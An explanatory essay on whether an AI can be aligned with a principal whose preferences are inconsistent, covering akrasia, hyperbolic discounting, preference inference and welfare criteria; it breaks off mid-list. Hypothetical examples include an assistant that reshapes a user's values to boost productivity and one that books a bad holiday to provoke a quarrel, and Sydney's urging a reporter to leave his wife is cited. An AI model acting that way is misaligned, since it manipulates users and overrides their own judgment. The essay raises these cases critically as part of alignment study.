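# Can an agent with inconsistent preferences be aligned with anything?

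## What it means to align with an agent that disagrees with itself

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people want them to. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives the field's central question as how to create an agent that behaves in accordance with "what a human wants". Economists, lawyers and political scientists know this difficulty, which is older than computers, as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal appoints someone to act on the principal's behalf but the two have different objectives. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) describes value alignment as the most general form of this problem.

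Both formulations assume that the principal's aims are consistent, but often they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives an everyday example: someone on the couch judges that it is time to turn off the television and grade papers, but keeps watching. Suppose an AI assistant controls her television. Switching it off would override what she is freely doing, while queuing the next episode would help her do what she thinks is worse. Because she wants to stop but keeps watching, an instruction to do what she wants gives the assistant no way to choose between these actions.

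A system is aligned with another agent, the principal, when it reliably serves what the principal wants or values. The alignment target is the thing about the principal that the system is meant to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates: the person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her objective interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as she or her society defines it. These mostly coincide for a clear-headed person with a simple errand, but they differ for the teacher, whose behaviour favours another episode and whose informed preference is probably for the papers. Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences include cases like hers, in which people choose things that harm them, sometimes because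 of addiction or because they steeply discount the future.

The choice of target has practical consequences. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to steer its training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that this technique treats all ratings the same, whether they express a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

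### Whether a person is aligned with herself

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) note that alignment is a relation, not a property of the AI system alone, so what it amounts to depends partly on the principal. They then ask whether this relation is reflexive, meaning that everything stands in it to itself, as with "is the same age as". One can test any proposed definition of alignment by putting the same person in both roles and asking whether she reliably serves what she wants. If she does, she is self-aligned under that definition. Kulveit and Hadshar think that for most existing definitions the answer is either unclear or plainly no.

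They illustrate the point with a toy model of the principal, which has three components:

- a set of parts, p₁ to pₙ, with different goals, motivations or preferences;
- a world model that all the parts share, in other words one common picture of how things stand and what leads to what;
- an aggregation procedure, Σ, which turns the parts' wishes into an action in the light of that picture.

The parts could be layers of preference and need not be little agents. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses two parts, an impulsive system and a reflective one. In the teacher, one part is a desire for rest and another is a desire to have the papers done, and Σ is whatever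 in her determines that she stays where she is.

One possible target is the output of Σ. With this target, the test of reflexivity rules out almost nothing. At any given moment the teacher does what her own procedure yields, so she counts as self-aligned while she watches, and would also count as self-aligned if she had got up. Kulveit and Hadshar raise two other worries. Aggregation procedures represent wishes imperfectly, as voting does, so a system that serves only the result will keep neglecting the parts that lose. This target may also be unstable, because a capable learner will work out the hidden parts and the procedure from their outputs, and can then win more approval by changing what goes on inside the person. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to help her be more productive at work. She also gives attention to friends, family, sports and art, and making her stop caring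 about them would probably increase the attention she gives to work, at least for a while. An assistant that serves what she asked for does this, even if it can tell that she never "really" wanted it.

The example counts most against literal obedience, which, as Gabriel notes, few technical researchers favour anyway. But an assistant that served her intentions would still have this problem, because her intentions also come from a procedure that the assistant can alter.

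Another target is the wishes of the parts. A system might learn them and replace Σ with something more powerful, such as longer deliberation or a better bargaining scheme. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, a user asks for help choosing a nice holiday destination for himself and his partner. The assistant simulates years of his inner dialogue and finds that he stays in the relationship only because he fears living alone, and would leave if he reflected for longer. It therefore books a horrible destination to provoke a quarrel. The assistant might be right about the parts, but it has discarded the user's own way of settling conflicts between them, which had so far kept him with his partner and led him to ask for a nice holiday.

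A cautious version would allow only Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one part better off and no part worse off. That rule would block the horrible hotel, which makes the part of the user that is attached to his partner worse off. It would also leave the teacher on her couch, because turning off the television would make the part of her that wants rest worse off.

Dropping the assumption of a shared world model raises a further difficulty. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that when players hold different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy for them must tend, over time, to favour the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Applied to the parts of one person, this means that some of her values could fade out because the parts that held them were poor forecasters, an outcome Kulveit and Hadshar find "somewhat cruel".

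The remaining target is a representation of the agent's parts, procedure and world model together, learned by a system with enough capacity to hold them all. The next step is presumably to give every component more computing power, and this creates a problem. A taste for sugar is easier to model than a wish to be a good parent, and nobody knows whether the two would keep their relative weight as the computation grew, or whether they should. The outcome may then depend more on what was easy to represent than on what the person wanted, and it could resemble the productivity case, the holiday case or neither. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that without an explicit account of how a system handles conflict in its principal, nearly any behaviour counts as aligned under some reading, even that of the Microsoft chatbot Sydney when it urged a reporter to leave his wife.

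### Kinds of inconsistency

An agent's preferences are inconsistent when no single stable ranking of outcomes can represent them. Preferences can be inconsistent in several ways, which pose different problems for anyone trying to serve the agent.

The simplest inconsistency is a cycle. A traveller prefers Lisbon to Oslo, Oslo to Vienna, and Vienna to Lisbon. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because Lisbon's number would have to be higher than Oslo's, Oslo's higher than Vienna's, and Vienna's higher than Lisbon's. Philosophers and economists use a "money pump" to show how such preferences can lose her money. Suppose she has a ticket to Vienna and £100, and will pay £1 to swap any ticket for one she prefers. She swaps Vienna for Oslo, Oslo for Lisbon, and Lisbon for Vienna, which leaves her with her original ticket and £97. After 33 rounds she has the same ticket and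 £1. The pump works only on someone who considers each trade separately, and a traveller who foresees the cycle can refuse the first swap. Even then, an assistant booking her trip has a problem, because whichever city it chooses, she would prefer one of the others.

Time inconsistency is a predictable reversal of preference between two options as the time of choice approaches. Kanwal and Tran summarise behavioural evidence that people often plan to wait for a reward when both options are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the time gets closer. Their preferences need not form a cycle at any single time. A person can have one consistent ranking on Monday and a different one on Friday, and an assistant has to know which ranking to follow.

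The teacher's conflict occurs within a single moment. She sincerely affirms her ranking while the credits roll, even as she acts against it. The assistant cannot resolve this by asking for her latest view, because that view is inconsistent with what she is doing.

A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's are consistent. A committee may approve a project in spring and refuse to fund it in autumn because different members prevailed. In the toy model, the members replace the parts and the voting rule replaces Σ. Philosophers have extended the concept of weakness of will to groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

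Incomplete preferences differ from inconsistent ones, although they can look similar from outside. A person's preferences are incomplete when, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models an individual as holding several priorities, each a complete and transitive ranking and each authoritative for her. Its running example is a runaway trolley that will spare one of two groups. If one group is a thousand strangers and the other contains her mother, her priorities of saving the most people and protecting her family strongly favor opposite choices. Flanigan and Si call this conflict. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, none of her priorities gives her much reason to choose either, which they call indifference. Slightly improving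 one option shows the difference. Adding something tasty to the sandwich gives an indifferent person a reason to choose it, but adding one more stranger to the thousand doesn't make the conflicted person's choice any easier.

Unlike a cycle, a gap in her preferences leaves room for a full ranking. When an assistant faces a gap, her preferences don't settle the choice, but as long as they contain no loop, someone can always extend them to a full ranking without overturning any of them. In a cycle, her preferences conflict, so every full ranking contradicts at least one of them.

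Gaps in a person's preferences are easy to mistake for contradictions when a researcher forces her to answer. Someone in real conflict who has to pick may pick arbitrarily, and differently the next time. Flanigan and Si also describe a subtler source of false inconsistency, which is that some priorities concern a whole decision rule rather than single cases. A person who wants harms not to fall disproportionately on a protected group cannot say whom to spare in one scenario without knowing who is spared in the rest, so her case-by-case answers may look erratic even though she holds one stable view. In their simulations, forcing answers reduced accuracy greatly on some measures and modestly on others, while letting respondents report indecision sped up learning considerably. Although the respondents were simulated, the results suggest asking whether a principal is inconsistent or only appears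 so because it was forced to answer.

### Akrasia and its rivals

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. This judgement is the agent's overall conclusion about what it would be best to do, and it can be mistaken. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most influential modern definition in 1970: an agent acts "incontinently" in doing *b* if and only if she does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that *a* would be better, all things considered.

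Davidson was certain that people sometimes intentionally do what they judge worse, yet two attractive principles seem to rule this out. The first is that an agent who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, will do *a* if she intentionally does either. The second is that an agent who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more. Together they imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges worse. Davidson responds by distinguishing the judgement that *a* is better "all things considered", meaning that all the considerations taken together favour it, from the outright judgement that *a* is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a detective who grants that the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard is guilty. The akratic agent likewise makes the first judgement about *a* but not the second. She does not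 contradict herself, but she is irrational, because she violates the principle of doing what she judges best on all the available reasons.

Michael Bratman's character Sam is a problem for this account. Sam has drunk much of a bottle of wine and is still drinking, although he needs a clear head in the morning. When asked how he can think it best to drink, he replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have judged outright that abstaining is better, and Davidson's two principles rule out making that judgement and still drinking. The example counts against Davidson's explanation of akrasia more than against his definition, which Sam appears to satisfy.

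In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Richard Holton thinks philosophers have misidentified weakness of will. He defines it as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations she expects to have. Holton imagines a man who is convinced by every argument that he should give up meat but eats it anyway. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps succumbing to rare steaks. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, he is akratic, meaning that he acts against his own judgment, but he is not weak-willed. Nor is someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and gives in to a terrible thirst, because revising that resolution is reasonable and persisting would be mere stubbornness.

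Holton first offered this as an account of what ordinary people mean by the phrase. He later grew less sure, and Holton and May (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, concluded from experiments that the everyday notion is more like a cluster concept, influenced by both broken resolutions and actions against one's own judgement. The distinction matters for an assistant however people use the phrase. An assistant can often observe a resolution, because people announce their resolutions and set alarms by them, but no record of behaviour will show whether a revision is unreasonable.

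Sceptics deny that the conflict exists in this form. Socrates held that nobody who believes a better course is open to him continues on his present one, and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued for the same view. Hare held that judgements such as "I ought to do *a*" serve to guide conduct, so accepting one involves accepting the command "let me do *a*", and nobody sincerely accepts a command addressed to himself without obeying it when he can. On this account, someone who seems to act against his own judgement (akrasia) is either unable to follow it or only professing other people's standards. J. L. Austin replied with the example of giving in to temptation at a college dinner and taking a second portion of ice cream "with calm and even with finesse".

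A milder and more believable sceptical view is that the agent has changed her mind. The teacher judged at six o'clock that she ought to work, but by nine she thinks another episode is best, and her action fits her present judgement. This surely happens a lot. Holton claims that temptation often shifts judgement and that resolutions block the shift. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues, however, that the second-order intention he relies on is as open to temptation as the first-order one. But Sam has not changed his mind, and his case is hard to dismiss as impossible.

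The dispute affects what the assistant should align with. If Hare is right, a system that infers people's values from their behaviour makes no mistake about anyone who knew her options and could have acted otherwise. If the teacher has changed her mind, the assistant need only follow her new view, unless her earlier one had some claim to protection. If she is akratic in Davidson's sense, following her behaviour means acting against the judgement she holds at the time. The same evening of television fits all of these descriptions, and the assistant cannot tell from her behaviour which one is correct.

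### Whether alignment needs a consistent principal

One position is that nobody can fully align a system with a person whose preferences are inconsistent. The traveller with cyclic preferences is the clearest support for this, since whatever she books, she prefers another option. A system whose principal makes conflicting demands must at some point refuse a request that it understands and could carry out, and its designer should state firmly when it may do so. One could object that it is unclear how a system that copied the person exactly, including any cycles, would be misaligned with her. But a system can share a person's preferences without helping to satisfy them. Someone who wants coffee wants a machine that makes it for her, and a machine that only wanted coffee too would not help.

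People who hold this position can look for consistency in an improved version of the person, as in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Or they can treat consistency as something to work towards. Kanwal and Tran do the latter, including coherence among the conditions that a person's preferences should continue to meet as AI systems influence them. Coherence alone would be a dangerous goal, because the productivity assistant achieves it by deleting everything that competes with work. Kanwal and Tran also require that the person endorse the changes on reflection and that the system not manipulate her, and these conditions provide most of the protection against this.

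The rival position is that a system can be aligned with an inconsistent principal if it has a suitable target, just as a good secretary can serve a muddled employer. Gabriel describes a "minimalist" conception of alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, without claiming to have found the best scheme. In the discussion under Kulveit and Hadshar's post, the commenter avturchin goes further and would replace value learning with "do what I said" plus a ban on damage. Kulveit answers that instructions need interpreting, that a strict ban could mean doing nothing because almost any action risks some damage, and that a strong learner will still discover what led the person to give the instructions.

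Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gives a defense of the position that is harder to answer. He accepts that a person's preferences, together with her preferences about those preferences, can settle into many different stable arrangements. He thinks plenty of these are good, so there is no need for a single right one, but people have to build a process of reasoning that is trustworthy by their own standards. Kulveit replied that he worried less about the number of stable arrangements than about setting up a process one does not understand and ending somewhere bad. He said he would trust humans who deliberated in a box for thousands of years, but not a series of ever more powerful language models left to deliberate about how to train the next, and Steiner granted the point.

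## A diner whose preferences reverse as the donut shop gets closer

Time inconsistency is probably the easiest of these inner conflicts to model exactly. Systems that learn people's preferences from their behaviour usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers people whose mistakes are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a system that treats all mistakes as random will conclude that he likes smoking, and it may be wrong about what he values even if it predicts his behaviour very well.

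Their main example is a person choosing where to eat. A small grid of streets contains a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2, with D1 slightly closer to the starting point. Alice takes the shortest path to the cafe, but it passes D2, and she stops there to eat donuts. Her behavior serves neither goal well, because D1 was closer if she wanted donuts, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the cafe. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the cafe.

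### How the preference reverses

Evans and colleagues explain both routes with hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter weights a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* controls how steeply she discounts. With *k* = 1, a reward one step away has half its full value and a reward two steps away has a third, but moving a reward from the thirtieth step to the thirty-first hardly changes its weight. If each step is a day, she takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, she switches and takes the $100.

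In the restaurant model, each place gives the diner one reward on arrival and another a step later. Some illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper, show how this produces Alice's behaviour. Donuts give her +10 on arrival and −10 one step later. The cafe gives −10 on arrival, perhaps because she finds the food dull, and then +20. Without discounting, donuts are worth 0 in total and the cafe is worth 10. Alice starts three steps from the donuts and five from the cafe. With *k* = 1, she values the two meals as follows:

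- donuts: 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50
- cafe: −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19

She therefore walks towards the cafe, and her values change as she goes.

| Steps to the donuts | Steps to the cafe | Value of donuts | Value of cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

The diner prefers donuts when she is one step from the shop. She has learned nothing about either meal since she set out, and her underlying rewards haven't changed.

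This could not happen to an exponential discounter, who gives a reward *d* steps away a weight of γ^*d* for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Each step she takes multiplies the value of both meals by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With these rewards, she prefers the cafe all the way if γ is above about 0.74 and donuts all the way if it is lower. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 result that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals.

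### What Alice and Beth expect of themselves

Alice and Beth discount the future in the same way, so discounting alone does not explain why Beth takes the long way round. Alice is naive, meaning she plans as though her later choices will follow her present evaluation, while Beth is sophisticated and predicts her later choices correctly.

Evans and colleagues express the difference in a pair of equations. Let *U*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *d* be the delay at which the agent is evaluating it. The expected value of an action is its own discounted reward plus the expected value of what follows:

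EU(*s*, *a*, *d*) = *U*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *kd*) + E[ EU(*s′*, *a′*, *d* + 1) ]

Here *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the agent expects to take in it. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(α · EU), so better actions are more likely. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows, the probability that she chooses the best one approaches 1.

The two types differ only in how they predict *a′*. A naive agent predicts it with the choice rule for delay *d* + 1, as if her future self would still discount the donuts as she does now. A sophisticated agent predicts it with the choice rule for delay 0, the rule she will actually use when she gets there. She still compares her options by her present values, because the equation discounts every later reward from the present.

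Alice thinks the short route is worth 1.19 because she expects to reach the cafe. Beth knows she would stop at D2, so to her the short route is worth only 0.50. If a detour reaches the cafe in seven steps, it is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97 to her, so she takes it. Without a detour, Beth would go straight to D1, or would walk past D2 if she valued the cafe enough to correctly predict that she could resist stopping there.

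Beth's foresight does not remove her inconsistency and can make her worse off. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone decides whether to buy a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, +30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home. At the desk, with *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Only a person who keeps to her original plan, whom Skalse and Abate call resolute, gets the benefits.

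Computer scientists have compared the two types across all tasks of a certain form. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a network of steps with costs, through which a naive planner chooses a path. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adds planners like Beth. Both papers use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting. The planner multiplies the cost of her current step by a constant *b* greater than 1 and treats all later steps alike, apart from any ordinary exponential discounting.

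Suppose *b* is 2, so a planner counts today's effort double, and a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday the naive planner compares 2 for working now with 1.5 for working on Friday, and waits. On Friday she compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again, so the report takes her 2.25 units. The sophisticated planner knows on Thursday that she would put the report off on Friday, so she compares 2 with 2.25 and writes it at once. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated planner's effort is never more than *b* times the minimum, while a naive planner's can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

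When the task is to collect rewards, the comparison reverses, and naive planners can do better than sophisticated ones. Suppose someone with *b* = 1.5 owns a bottle of wine whose value grows by 40 per cent a year for ten years. In the ninth year she would drink it, because she values drinking it now at 1.5 times its current value, and waiting another year would multiply that value by only 1.4. If she is sophisticated, she knows this in the eighth year. Waiting would then gain her only one year's growth, so she drinks it in the eighth year instead. The same reasoning applies in every earlier year, so she opens the bottle at once. A naive owner keeps expecting to wait until the tenth year and drinks it in the ninth. Kleinberg and colleagues show that naive planners always get at least 1/*b* of the best possible reward, whereas sophisticated planners may get an exponentially small share.

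It is therefore a mistake to assume that a self-aware person always does what she really wants. Beth's detour serves her preferences at the start of her walk, given what she expects her later selves to do. In other situations, the same kind of foresight leads people to give up on things they value highly.

### Inferring preferences from the route

An assistant watching Alice sees only her path. Evans and colleagues have it reason backwards by Bayes' rule. They describe a possible agent by five features: her beliefs about the world, her rewards *U*, her type *Y* (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her discount rate *k* and her reliability α. If θ stands for one combination of these, then

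P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The prior P(θ) treats all values within fixed ranges as equally likely. To find the likelihood P(actions | θ), the program runs the planning equations forward and calculates how probable the observed path would be for an agent described by θ. It does this for a grid of possible agents and keeps a probability for each one, so it can divide probability among an odd taste, a false belief and a lapse as explanations for a strange path.

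The program infers from Alice's path that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but she cannot value it much more, or she would have resisted the donuts. This range is narrow in the illustrative numbers: with everything else fixed, the cafe's later reward has to lie between about 15.2 and 20.8 for her to set out for the cafe and then stop for donuts.

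Beth's path has another explanation when the observer is unsure what she knows. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there thinking it was open and then settled for the cafe. The program gives this explanation high probability only if she both believed the shop was open and wanted noodles very much.

In three episodes, one agent eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. A program that assumes consistent preferences infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The program that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that she prefers the cafe, even though she chose it less often. This is because she took the long route to the cafe, which passes no donut shop, and a longing for donuts cannot explain that route. The probability is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the prior, rising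 when the researchers assume that very erratic behaviour is less likely.

The researchers then asked people to explain the same paths. In one experiment, 120 participants saw two episodes that suggested a liking for the cafe, and then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route on a three-point scale. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above a wish for variety or a plain preference for donuts or a long walk. In another experiment, 31 people wrote explanations of Alice's path and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's, without seeing any earlier episodes. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program's three most plausible explanations were the same as theirs in each case.

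Another 50 participants saw the three episodes, and 54 per cent, plus or minus 7, concluded that the agent preferred the cafe. That range includes an even split, so the result is only weak evidence that people reach the program's conclusion. It is clearer evidence against the assumption that people take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one.

Agreement with human observers also cannot show that the inference is right. Evans and colleagues use human judgement as their standard and name finding alternatives as a priority for later work. In their program's output, the agent "prefers" the cafe if the cafe has the higher total before discounting. This definition assumes that temptation obscures what someone wants. The participants may share that assumption, but their agreement with the program is not independent evidence for it.

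### What behaviour leaves open

More data might not settle the matter either. Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They assume that the observer knows exactly how the person discounts and plans, and has seen enough to know how likely she is to take each action in every state. They then prove how much about her rewards would still be unknown.

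For both naive and sophisticated planners who sometimes slip in the way Alice does, an observer can infer only the differences in value between the actions available in each state, because adding the same amount to the value of all of them doesn't change the observed behaviour. This is also true of exponential discounters, but it doesn't matter if the observer only wants to predict what they will do in the same surroundings. It is a problem when the observer wants to use the inferred rewards with a different discount function, for example to work out what a hyperbolic discounter would do if she were consistent.

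Skalse and Abate prove that this fails in almost every environment that always ends after a limited number of steps. The only other condition is that the person's choice of action can make at least one non-final state more or less likely. If two discount functions give different relative weight to a reward one step away, then for every reward function there is a second reward function that produces the same behaviour as the first under one discount function and different behaviour under the other.

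Compare the naive person above with someone who gets +1 from buying a gym membership, perhaps because she likes feeling like a member, and −1 from exercising, with no benefits afterwards. Both value joining at 1 and leaving at 0 when they are at the desk, and exercising at −1 and going home at 0 once they are in the gym. They behave identically, including how often they slip. But the first would gain 13 by joining and exercising and lose 1 by joining and going home, while the second does best by joining and going home. An assistant trying to help each reach her undiscounted best would push the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it couldn't tell them apart from their behavior at this gym, however many visits it observed.

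The proof shows that a rival explanation exists, but not how plausible it is. Few people enjoy paying for a gym they get no benefit from, so a sensible prior would make the second person unlikely. Evans and colleagues get usable answers from a few short paths partly by making assumptions of this kind, such as tying a pair of rewards to each restaurant. Changing the environment also helps tell the two people apart. If the gym offered a contract that obliged members to exercise, the second person would prefer the ordinary membership, while the first, who expects to exercise anyway, would see no difference. So the theorem does not rule out learning about Alice, but part of the answer depends on the observer's assumptions. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, on irrational agents in general, extends the difficulty to an observer who does not know how the person plans.

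### Which evaluation counts

Even if the assistant knew every number in the example, it would still need to know whether to serve the ranking Alice has at the start of her walk or the one she has a step from the shop.

Economists face this question when they judge policies on saving or addiction. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) reports that those who use the quasi-hyperbolic model tend to adopt one of two standards. One treats the person at each moment as a separate self and counts a change as better only if it is a Pareto improvement among these selves. This standard can't settle which option is better for Alice, since sending her to the cafe is worse for the self at the donut shop. The other, the long-run criterion, removes the extra weight on the present and evaluates choices by the exponential discounting that remains.

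On the long-run criterion, Alice's choice of donuts is a mistake. Without discounting, the cafe beats donuts by 10 to 0, and it still wins at any plausible discount rate over a walk of a few minutes. A hyperbolic discounter comes closest to this undiscounted ranking when both meals are far away, because the differences in weight between the individual rewards become negligible. The criterion therefore gives authority to a ranking that Alice actually holds when she is far enough from the donuts.

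It is less obvious why a choice made from a distance should count for more. Bernheim and Rangel note that one can defend the earlier choice because it avoids the psychological processes that cause lapses of self-control, or the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualise it from afar. With donuts the first argument may seem right, but the case is harder for someone who plans every January to work through the summer and every July takes a holiday with her children. Her behaviour fits the same equations, and it would be odd to assume without further evidence that the January plan was the undistorted one.

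Bernheim and Rangel offer a rule that favours neither of a person's conflicting choices. Roughly, option *x* is better for her than option *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. They describe each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", such as the time of choice or the way someone presents the options, which may influence her but has no bearing on how good each option is. An evaluator follows her choices if they agree across all such conditions, and otherwise leaves the comparison unsettled. The relation never forms a cycle, so someone using it cannot become a money pump like the traveller with her tickets. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that every other rule that never overrules a choice is less decisive.

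They argue for counting the time of choice as an ancillary condition, and their argument applies directly to an assistant. One could remove Alice's inconsistency by redescribing her options as "the cafe, chosen by Alice at noon" and "the cafe, chosen by Alice at five past". But an assistant that decides for her faces different options, such as "the cafe, chosen by the assistant at noon", and nothing Alice has done shows what she thinks of those. To take any guidance from her choices, the assistant has to treat the cafe as the same option throughout and accept that she has chosen inconsistently.

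The rule ranks neither meal above the other, because Alice chooses the cafe from three steps away and donuts from one step away. It can still rank other options. If she never picks stale donuts when fresh ones are available, fresh ones are better for her, and the assistant can act on that. Beth's detour does not settle the main question, because it is also a choice made from a distance. If someone set her down next to D2, she would presumably choose donuts.

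An evaluator can make the rule more decisive by excluding some choices as unfit guidance, such as those made while the person was confused or manipulated. Excluding the choice at the shop makes the rule favor the cafe, while excluding the choice at the start makes it favor donuts. Bernheim and Rangel want evaluators to defend such exclusions openly and, where possible, by objective criteria, and they accept that patterns of choice alone cannot settle which of these two choices to exclude. Their rule shows where the long-run criterion goes beyond the evidence, but it gives an assistant choosing a route for Alice no reason to prefer the cafe or the donuts.

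Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, challenge the whole idea of "preference purification", their term for correcting people's choices to recover their real preferences. In their view, this means picturing a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, and working out what the inner agent would do if the shell did not interfere. Psychologists have found the mechanisms that make up the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

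To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. If SuperReasoner concluded that fruit was more valuable, he would have the self-control to choose it. But he may know everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit and still be unable to rank one above the other by reasoning. He could then follow his inclination towards whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making a mistake. If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner might fill the gap arbitrarily, and it would be a stretch to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

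The model of Alice contains such an inner agent. Her rewards *U* are fixed and consistent, her discount rate *k* distorts them, and the program of Evans and colleagues tries to remove the distortion. The +10 for the cafe follows from the assumption that the same rewards lie behind both of her evaluations. A real Alice may have no single set of rewards, and may weigh pleasure against health differently when she smells donuts than when she doesn't. Infante and colleagues cite a similar case from a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar is the mistake.

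The objection is weaker for Beth, and Infante and colleagues come close to saying so. They think a model of two competing systems is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, or for a former user who deliberately avoids cues that could bring on a relapse. They are more sceptical when economists extend it to everyday inconsistencies. Beth takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop, so she treats her later preference for donuts as a threat. Joe does nothing to guard against the influence of the cake's position. Someone who claims that Beth's earlier evaluation has more authority can cite her behaviour without assuming a perfect reasoner inside her. But the gym and wine cases show that this evidence has limits, because the same foresight can also lead a person away from what she values most.

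*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality can explain what purified preferences are without an inner rational agent. This removes the implausible psychology, but coherence alone does not determine which way an assistant should correct Alice. She could become coherent by keeping to her plan for the cafe, or by admitting at the start that she is going out for donuts. Something else about her, such as a resolution, a considered judgement or regret afterwards, would have to favour one correction over the other, and the gridworld model contains none of these.

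An assistant could try to avoid the question by telling Alice what Beth already knows. At the start of Alice's walk, it could say that she will probably stop at D2 and that there is another way round. At that point she values the detour at 0.97 and the short route at 0.50, so she would take the detour without any pressure. The same warning one step from the shop would make no difference, because by then she wants the donuts and knows it. By warning her early, the assistant favors the evaluation she has at the start, even though it has only told her the truth.

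## A smoker who wants to quit

A woman smokes about fourteen cigarettes a day and tells people she wishes she did not. An assistant that does her shopping has to decide whether to keep ordering cigarettes. In Alice's case, the observer assumed from the start that any lapse came from discounting the future in a particular way. This assistant starts without knowing what the smoker's weaknesses might be, so it has to work out from her behaviour both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

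### What complete observation leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how far an observer could get with this task if it never ran out of data. Their description of a person has three components:

- a policy, π, which specifies what she does in every possible situation;
- a reward function, *R*, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it;
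- a planner, *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and lapses.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with the smoker's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly. It can therefore predict what she will do in any situation and would learn nothing from watching her longer. Its only remaining task is to split π into the right planner and reward function.

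Some ways of splitting a policy work for anyone, however absurd they are. Applied to the smoker, they give three accounts of her:

- She wants nothing. Her reward is 0 whatever happens, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless of the reward function.
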